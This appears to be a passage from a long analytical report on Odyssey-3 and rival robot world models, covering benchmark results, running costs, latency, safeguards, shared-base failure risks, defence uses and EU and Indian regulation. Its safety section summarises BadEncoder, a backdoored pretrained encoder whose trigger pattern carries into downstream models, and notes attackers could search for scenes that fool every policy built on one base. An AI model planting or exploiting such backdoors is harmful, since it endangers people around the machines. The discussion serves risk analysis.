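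The comparison can't separate the effect of video from that of text, because Cosmos 3 itself starts from a vision-language model. Physical Intelligence has also released newer models than π0.5, and the published results don't include Google's Gemini Robotics models. The table therefore shows only that good world-action models from 2026 beat a strong open VLA from 2025.

Success rates also fell when Nvidia made the instructions vague, from 36.8 to 20.6 per cent for Cosmos 3 Nano and from 28.0 to 15.2 per cent for π0.5. On complex tasks with vague instructions, the two models succeeded 4.1 and 5.3 per cent of the time. Odyssey's lamp demonstration was a task of this kind, because the instruction left out a step.

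A fairer comparison gives both types of model the same robot data. Pai and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 and reported that their video-based policy needed about a tenth as much robot data as a conventional VLA design. That result supports Odyssey's central argument more directly than the leaderboards do.

World-action models have also led RoboDojo, another simulation benchmark, since Odyssey-3's launch. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026), Robotera's VPP2 held first place in October, and the company reported 58.5 per cent success on real two-arm robots "zero-shot", which usually means without further training for the test. By 1 December, a model from Manifold AI had taken the lead with an average success rate of only 36.05 per cent, ahead of entries from Nvidia, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence, according to 环球网's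 *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

### Predicting without pixels

Meta's V-JEPA models learn from video without generating it. Yann LeCun, who proposed the approach while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting pixels wastes capacity on unpredictable and irrelevant details.

Suppose a robot in a kitchen must pick up a cup that fills 0.4 per cent of the picture, while a tree outside the window fills 30 per cent. If the error per pixel is the same everywhere, reducing the error on the tree by 2 per cent cuts the total error by 0.6 per cent, while getting the cup exactly right cuts it by only 0.4 per cent. Training will therefore push the network to learn about the tree.

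V-JEPA hides part of a video and predicts an abstract description of it:

*L* = ‖ *P*(*E*(visible part)) − *Ē*(hidden part) ‖

The encoder *E* turns video into lists of numbers, and *P* is the predictor. *Ē*, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, supplies the target. The lists can leave out the position of every leaf, so the predictor doesn't have to guess it.

The encoder could reduce this objective's error to zero by giving every video the same description, but the model would then have learned nothing. The slowly updated copy helps to prevent this. Pixel prediction doesn't have this problem, because the real picture is a fixed target.

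Meta showed in 2025 that the approach can control a robot. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and its predictor then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of DROID recordings. To move an arm, the system receives a picture of the goal and searches for the action *a* that brings the predicted result closest to it:

minimise ‖ *P*(*E*(current view), *a*) − *E*(goal picture) ‖

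Meta tested this on Franka arms in two laboratories that hadn't contributed to the training data. The arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with 65 to 80 per cent success. Odyssey-3 still has no published success rate on real robots with so little machine data. Meta's tasks were simple, though, and someone had to supply pictures of the goal.

Defenders of pixel prediction can reply that video models no longer work on raw pixels. Odyssey-3 probably predicts compressed latents, as its predecessor did, and its action decoder can use internal features without a finished picture. This addresses only part of LeCun's objection, because the latents must still contain enough information to redraw details such as leaves.

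A better reply is that nobody knows in advance which details are irrelevant. A hairline crack or a thin cable may look like background texture until the robot has to deal with it, and an abstract description that leaves out the cable can't help the robot avoid it. People can also check generated video for mistakes, and other policies can train in it. V-JEPA would need an additional network to turn its predictions into a camera view.

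The better approach probably depends on the job. Abstract prediction may well be more efficient for choosing a robot arm's next movement, but Odyssey also wants to sell a simulator, which needs pictures.

### Simulators and scene generators

Some world models generate surroundings but don't control anything in them. Decart's Oasis 3 simulates driving, and developers can change the location, road surface and weather, or add hazards. As with Nvidia's OmniDreams, the car's own software does the steering. TechRound reports that Decart says it can adapt the system to off-road vehicles, humanoids and industrial drones. These plans are for simulated training environments, so each machine would still need its own control policy.

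World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs a place from one or more photographs. It gives precise control over the camera and can show the place from any chosen position, in videos of up to a minute. With two or three photographs, the reconstruction is usually faithful, and the model invents whatever the photographs don't show.

Atlas is an autoregressive diffusion transformer, like Odyssey-3, so what a world model can control depends on its inputs rather than its architecture. Atlas learned how a view changes when the camera moves, and its controls don't include pushing a chair or turning a robot's wrist. World Labs does offer it for turning real places into simulated ones for robots. A robotics company could have a robot practice in such a scene, but would need a physics engine or another model to calculate what happens when the robot touches something.

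The two kinds of company may not stay separate. AMD, whose venture arm invested in Odyssey, agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, Popa reports.

### What is new in Odyssey-3

The table compares systems that choose actions, so it leaves out Oasis 3 and Atlas.

| System | Learned first from | How it produces actions | Data for the machine | Machines | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
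| Odyssey-3 | Video and simulation | Separate decoder for each machine | From 2 hours (a game) to tens of hours (arms) | Arms, humanoids, car, drones, games | Odyssey; Flexion's results come through Odyssey |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Text, images, video, sound, actions | Generates actions with video | 350 hours | Franka arm | Nvidia; other laboratories through RoboArena |
| Praxis-1 | Video | Generates actions with video | Fine-tuning for each robot | Partners make a humanoid, an arm and a packing station | Runway |
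| π0.5 | Images and text, then many robots | Small flow-matching network | 350 hours for RoboLab | Arms, some on wheeled bases | Physical Intelligence; Nvidia on RoboLab |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Google's general Gemini model | VLA | Robot demonstrations | Humanoids | Google DeepMind |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video, without generating pixels | Searches for actions that reach a pictured goal | Under 62 hours | Franka arm | Meta |

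Odyssey's basic design has clear precedents. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato, a single network, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. In 2024, Doshi, Walke and colleagues published CrossFormer, a single policy for arms, wheeled robots, four-legged robots and quadcopters. It has a shared transformer with separate outputs for different kinds of control, much like a base model with decoders. CrossFormer controlled all of those machines with one set of weights, and Odyssey hasn't shown that its model can do the same for its own machines.

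Three earlier systems, *mimic-video*, DreamZero and Cosmos 3, also learned from video before learning to act. Comma.ai had already trained a driving policy in a learned world model and tested it on real roads.

Odyssey's main novelty is the range of machines it has adapted one video model to control. None of the other systems in the table has a comparable public record across arms, humanoids, a car on real roads, drones and commercial games. A car and a gripper have little in common except that both operate in the physical world, so success with both would suggest that the base model has learned something general. But without tests on a different base model, the range could also reflect Odyssey's skill at training policies.

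Needing so little machine data would be a larger advance if the policies prove reliable. Twenty hours of data is very little for a car, but it is unclear where those hours came from, which weakens the comparison. V-JEPA 2 had already shown useful results on robot arms with a similar amount of data.

Odyssey's lead in the range of machines its model can control may not last long. On 11 November, the video company Runway released the weights of Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions together. Runway's *Praxis-1* presents the model as a way to turn video pretraining into control of real robots, which is also Odyssey's aim. The launch partners make a legged humanoid, a six-jointed industrial arm and a two-armed packing station, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026).

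Cameron had excluded Runway's whole-clip video generator from his definition of a world model. If Praxis-1 works well on those robots, a company may be able to build a good policy without starting from an interactive world model. Developers can also download Praxis-1, adapt it to their own machine and publish the results, whereas access to Odyssey-3 depends on Odyssey.

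## Running the model on real machines: delay, cost and safety

A company that licenses Odyssey-3 must keep the 14-billion-parameter model running for as long as its machines are working. Where the company runs the model affects the cost of each task, how quickly a machine can react and what happens when a connection fails.

### The price of switching on a lamp

The computing needed to plug in a lamp and switch it on costs about 20 cents, according to an estimate in 송's account of Cameron's December interview. The figure covers only running the model. Cameron expects it to fall as Odyssey serves the model more efficiently.

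Twenty cents is a lot for this job. A person who earns $20 an hour and takes ten seconds costs less than 6 cents. Failed attempts need computing too, so if every attempt costs the same and half of them fail, each lit lamp costs 40 cents.

송 doesn't say how long the 20-cent task took. If it took one minute, the arms would cost $12 an hour to run, and if it took five, $2.40. Air Street Press reports that Hawke put the cost of his shared *GoldenEye* demonstration in June at about $1.50 an hour on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At that price, 20 cents buys eight minutes of one chip. Unless the arms were very slow, controlling them probably took more than one such chip or a more expensive one.

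Computing costs grow with the number of robots. At $6 an hour each, a thousand robots working 16 hours a day would need $96,000 of computing daily. Sri Elaprolu, who directs an AI science and engineering team at AWS, raised this problem at re:Invent. He says in 智东西's *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026) that companies with large fleets may look for smaller models or use quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits.

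Odyssey says it has granted more than ten licences in two months. These could divide this cost in several ways. Under a flat fee, Odyssey would gain from every saving in computing. Under an hourly price, the robot maker would pay for the extra time a slow policy takes. The source doesn't report the terms.

### What the Trainium figures mean

Odyssey and AWS said that in training Odyssey-3 on Trainium 3 chips, they had raised utilisation above 85 per cent in the most compute-heavy part of the work and improved performance per dollar 3.5 times.

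Utilisation usually means the share of a chip's maximum speed that a program achieves. It can be high for one part of a program but much lower overall. For example, if a part with 70 per cent of the arithmetic runs at 85 per cent of the maximum speed and the rest runs at 30 per cent, the average for the whole program is 55 per cent.

송 doesn't give a baseline for the 3.5-fold improvement. Elaprolu says Trainium delivers 30 to 50 per cent more effective performance than comparable chips in some cases. Even at 50 per cent, a further factor of 2.3 would have to come from something else, such as lower prices or better software. Both of Odyssey's figures also concern training, so they don't show that running a robot became 3.5 times cheaper.

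The next chip may help more with running costs. AWS plans to release Trainium 4 in the second half of 2027 with ten times the computing performance of Trainium 3 and five times the memory bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Memory bandwidth often limits a chatbot's speed because the chatbot writes one token at a time and the chip must read its parameters from memory for each one. A video model processes thousands of positions in each pass, so arithmetic is more likely to limit its speed.

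Each position takes about two operations per parameter, so one pass over 6,240 positions takes roughly 175 trillion operations (6,240 × 2 × 14 billion). AWS lists Trainium 3's maximum speed as 2.52 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, one pass would take 69 milliseconds and four would take 278, far too long for 20 frames a second. Odyssey must therefore compress its video more than this example assumes, make fewer passes or divide the work among several chips. At ten times the speed, four passes would take 28 milliseconds on one chip.

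### In the cloud or on the machine

Cameron wants to run the robot's model in the cloud and send its output to the machine over a connection such as Starlink. He thinks confining a system to local hardware handicaps it, and he doubts that open models running on the machine will become the norm. He says factories need speed and reliability but can connect their robots by Ethernet and Wi-Fi, while a household robot doesn't need to move quickly.

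There are good economic reasons to run the model in a data centre instead of on the robot. If a household robot worked one hour a day, its onboard chip would be idle 96 per cent of the time, while a chip in a data centre could serve other robots during those hours. A 100-watt onboard computer would also use a tenth of a 1-kilowatt-hour battery every hour.

Elaprolu would divide the work by how quickly each task needs a response. He recommends the cloud for training, simulation and data storage. He would then shrink the trained model and install it on the robot, which should handle real-time movement and emergency stops itself because waiting for the cloud adds delay. AWS also sells software for running models on devices, but its main business is cloud computing, so it has little reason to exaggerate the cloud's limits.

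At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves 13.9 metres a second, or about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. The table compares the car with slower machines.

| Delay | Car at 50 km/h | Drone at 2 m/s | Gripper at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 0.56 m | 8 cm | 1 cm |
| 100 milliseconds | 1.4 m | 20 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 500 milliseconds | 6.9 m | 1 m | 12.5 cm |

The camera and the model add to the network delay. If the camera takes 33 milliseconds to supply a new picture, the network round trip takes 40 and the model takes 50, then 123 milliseconds pass before the brakes begin to respond.

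A steady delay of this size can be acceptable. A human driver takes roughly a second to react, during which the car travels 14 metres. Interruptions are more dangerous. If the connection freezes for two seconds, the car travels 28 metres without new instructions. A connection that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for an average of 29 seconds per eight-hour shift.

Planning ahead can cover short gaps. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 policy, for example, plans about two seconds of arm movement at a time. A world model could also predict the scene when its command arrives and choose an action for that scene. Neither method helps if a child steps into the road after the car has sent its latest picture.

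Odyssey already has experience with remote computing. Its 2025 video preview ran on H100 chips in the United States and the EU, with a delay of 40 milliseconds under ideal conditions, according to the news site The Decoder. Hawke's audience played *GoldenEye* on chips that he said were "probably in Spain". An occasional late frame matters much less in a game than when a model is controlling a car.

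Running Odyssey-3 on board looks difficult but possible. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 273 gigabytes a second. At two bytes per parameter, reading the whole model takes about 103 milliseconds. Quantising the model to half a byte per parameter would cut this to 26 milliseconds but might make the policy less accurate. Both times are lower limits because they exclude the time spent on arithmetic.

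Smaller models make on-board computing more attractive. Black Forest Labs' open robot-control model has half as many parameters as Odyssey-3, and the company says it runs up to 3.95 times as fast as the previous best open model. A robot maker can install it without depending on a supplier's servers. Small models may still do worse than large ones on difficult tasks.

Popa doesn't report where Odyssey-3 ran during the road test in India or the indoor drone flights. The car could have carried a large computer. A small drone is less likely to have carried one, because a Jetson Thor alone can draw 130 watts. It may have sent pictures to a nearby computer instead. If the car depended on a mobile connection, network delays rather than bad driving may have caused some interventions.

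Cameron compares a world model to muscle memory, which by Elaprolu's test belongs on the machine, while deliberate reasoning can usually wait for a distant server. Running all of Odyssey-3 in the cloud therefore seems slightly odd. A small version of the world model could control movement locally and query a larger one in unfamiliar situations, provided the machine can stop safely while it waits.

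### Safeguards with 50 milliseconds to spare

A chatbot's developer can delay a reply while another model checks it. Cameron told Masters of Scale that a world model may have only 50 milliseconds to simulate the next moment, which makes safeguards "a real research challenge". He said the problem is unsolved and that safety methods for world models are less mature than those for language models.

Odyssey is exploring safeguards inside the model and in a *harness*, the software that surrounds it. Cameron gave the example of a driving harness that supplies the rules of the road, such as which side to drive on, and helps the model handle particular events. He said the harness could also include an instruction not to hallucinate, but such an instruction works only if the model can detect its own mistakes.

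Separate software can enforce some limits without relying on the model. Suppose a robot arm moves at speed *v*, brakes at *b*, and takes time *d* to begin braking. The distance it needs to stop is:

stopping distance = *v* *d* + *v*² / (2*b*)

A robot arm moving at 0.5 metres a second needs about 9 centimetres to stop, given a delay of 50 milliseconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared. A simple program can calculate this distance almost instantly and stop the arm when a person comes closer than that.

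The program still needs the person's position. If it gets that position from the base model, it will miss anyone the base model misses. A light curtain or a pressure-sensitive floor detects people without relying on the model.

Cameron said Odyssey had made great progress on safeguards, but he gave no test results and didn't list any uses the company forbids. A licensee would need to know, for example, how often the model fails to detect people in poor light, what happens when a camera fails, and whether Odyssey tested the version the licensee would receive.

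### One flaw in many machines

Suppose the base model produces the same internal features for an open doorway and a closed glass door. In symbols:

if *f*(open) = *f*(closed), then *D*(*f*(open)) = *D*(*f*(closed))

Here *f* is the base model and *D* is any decoder that relies only on the base model's features. A drone's decoder and a humanoid's decoder may issue completely different commands, but neither can treat the two doors differently. Training either decoder further won't help, because the features lack the information it needs.

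A machine can avoid the flaw if it has another source of information, such as a distance sensor that detects glass. Adjusting the base model for that machine might also restore the missing distinction. Some flaws won't matter to every machine. For example, a robot arm bolted to a table isn't affected by a flaw that only matters when moving through doors.

Sharing a base can make two policies fail in the same scenes, even if it doesn't make either fail more often. If each policy fails in 10 per cent of scenes and their failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 per cent. If one flaw in the base causes half of each policy's failures, and in the same scenes, both fail in just over 5 per cent. A company that installed the second policy as a backup, assuming unrelated failures, would get much less protection than it expected.

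Research on other AI systems partly supports the concern. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often several systems failed the same people, compared with how often this would happen if the failures were independent. Sharing training data reliably made failures coincide more. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Whether Odyssey freezes its base model during adaptation therefore matters for safety as well as data efficiency.

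Using different base models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one leaderboard, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had at least four possible answers, so random errors would match at most a third of the time. Models from different companies often learn from similar data, and world models trained on internet video could too.

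Deliberate flaws can also survive adaptation. In *BadEncoder* (2022), Jia, Liu and Gong altered a pretrained image model so that a chosen visual pattern would cause errors. Classifiers built on that model for different tasks inherited the fault. The study tested image classifiers rather than robots, but the basic structure was the same, with a shared base and a separate output network for each task.

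*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models for robots under seven kinds of change, including changes to lighting, camera position, the robot's starting pose and the layout of objects. Success fell from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent under modest changes, and the models were especially sensitive to camera position and starting pose. Models with different designs had similar weaknesses, perhaps because they had learned from the same demonstrations.

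Repairing a shared base can also help every machine at once. Odyssey could search for faults before customers find them, as its PROWL agent did in *Minecraft*, but an attacker could use a similar search to find scenes that confuse every policy built on the base.

Repairing the base can cause new faults. For example, training it to recognise glass may also change the features that a car's decoder uses for wet roads, so engineers would have to retest every decoder. If the model runs in the cloud, Odyssey could replace it for every customer overnight, but it would be safer to update a few machines first and keep the old version available.

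Engineers could measure how much sharing a base model affects failures by giving a robot arm, a car and a drone the same disturbances, such as glare, a dirty lens or a transparent obstacle. They could then repeat the test with decoders built on a different base. If the machines failed on the same disturbances much more often with the shared base, companies would know not to use it for both a machine and its backup.

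### Defence

Cameron lists defence among the industries Odyssey intends to explore, along with cars, robots, gaming and health care. He has some experience of military sites because his earlier company, Voyage, focused on slow-moving places such as retirement communities and military bases. In-Q-Tel is one of Odyssey's investors, as The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup* also notes. The fund looks for technology that could be useful to US intelligence and security agencies, but its investment isn't evidence of a military contract or a weapon.

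Odyssey-3's abilities would be easy to use for both civilian and military work. A drone that can fly indoors without satellite navigation could search a damaged building for survivors or help soldiers scout it, and a simulator could train drones for either task.

The shared base makes it harder to keep any promise to separate these uses. Odyssey could refuse to supply a decoder for a weapon, but a customer with access to the base could train one itself. If the model ran on Odyssey's servers, the company could monitor use and end access. But a military customer would probably want to run the model on its own hardware, since an enemy could jam the connection to those servers.

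US Defense Department policy requires commanders and operators to retain appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and requires testing of autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Odyssey's contract terms may therefore be an important limit on these uses.

### Which rules apply

Section 2B of India's Motor Vehicles Act, added in 2019, lets the central government exempt certain types of vehicle from the Act to encourage research. A test car with a licensed driver at the wheel may not need an exemption, and Popa doesn't report whether Odyssey sought one.

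Removing that driver would be a much bigger step. Nitin Gadkari, India's transport minister, said in 2023 that he would never allow driverless cars because they would take away drivers' jobs. If the test car killed or seriously injured someone, section 164 of the Act would require its owner or insurer to pay a fixed sum without proof of fault, whether the mistake came from the base model or the driving policy.

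Public reporting would make road tests more informative. When Cameron's former employer Cruise tested cars in California, it had to report its mileage and each time the automated system disengaged. The same figures for India would help readers interpret Odyssey's ratio of 77 per cent.

The EU has several laws that affect these machines, with different starting dates.

| EU rules | Apply from | Main duties fall on |
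|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Base model's maker |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Makers of products and components |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Machine's maker |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 | System's provider and user |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Usually the product's maker |

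The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, set the last two dates by postponing the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties include managing risks, keeping records and allowing human oversight.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that an outside body must approve. A robot maker would have to check the amended text for its type of machine. For cars and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the details to vehicle and aviation law.

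This definition gives robot makers another reason to keep emergency stops separate from the learned policy. If a simple circuit stops the arm and the policy only chooses ordinary movements, the maker can argue that the policy isn't a safety component. That argument is much weaker if the policy has to detect people and stop the arm.

Odyssey may have duties of its own as the maker of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a model qualifies if it can generate video from text and its training took more than 10²³ operations, unless its abilities are narrow. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each position, so a 14-billion-parameter model reaches that level after about 1.2 trillion positions. At 6,240 positions per frame and 20 frames a second, that is about 2,650 hours of video, or about 42,000 hours with 16 times more compression.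 Even the larger figure is modest for a model trained on internet video.

If Odyssey offers the model in the EU, it will probably have to give customers technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Customers that train a decoder wouldn't normally take on these duties. EU guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training on a few dozen hours of demonstrations would use far less.

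The machine's maker remains responsible for the complete product, including its sensors, speed limits and tests in the places where customers will use it. To do this well, the maker needs Odyssey to disclose known failures and announce updates in advance. The AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

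A person injured by a robot running Odyssey-3 may have a claim against both Odyssey and the robot's maker. The new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, so hosting the model there doesn't remove Odyssey's responsibility. The directive also covers defective components as well as finished machines. If a fault in Odyssey-3 made a humanoid defective, the victim could seek full compensation from either company, and the two could then settle their shares between themselves. A maker can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces.
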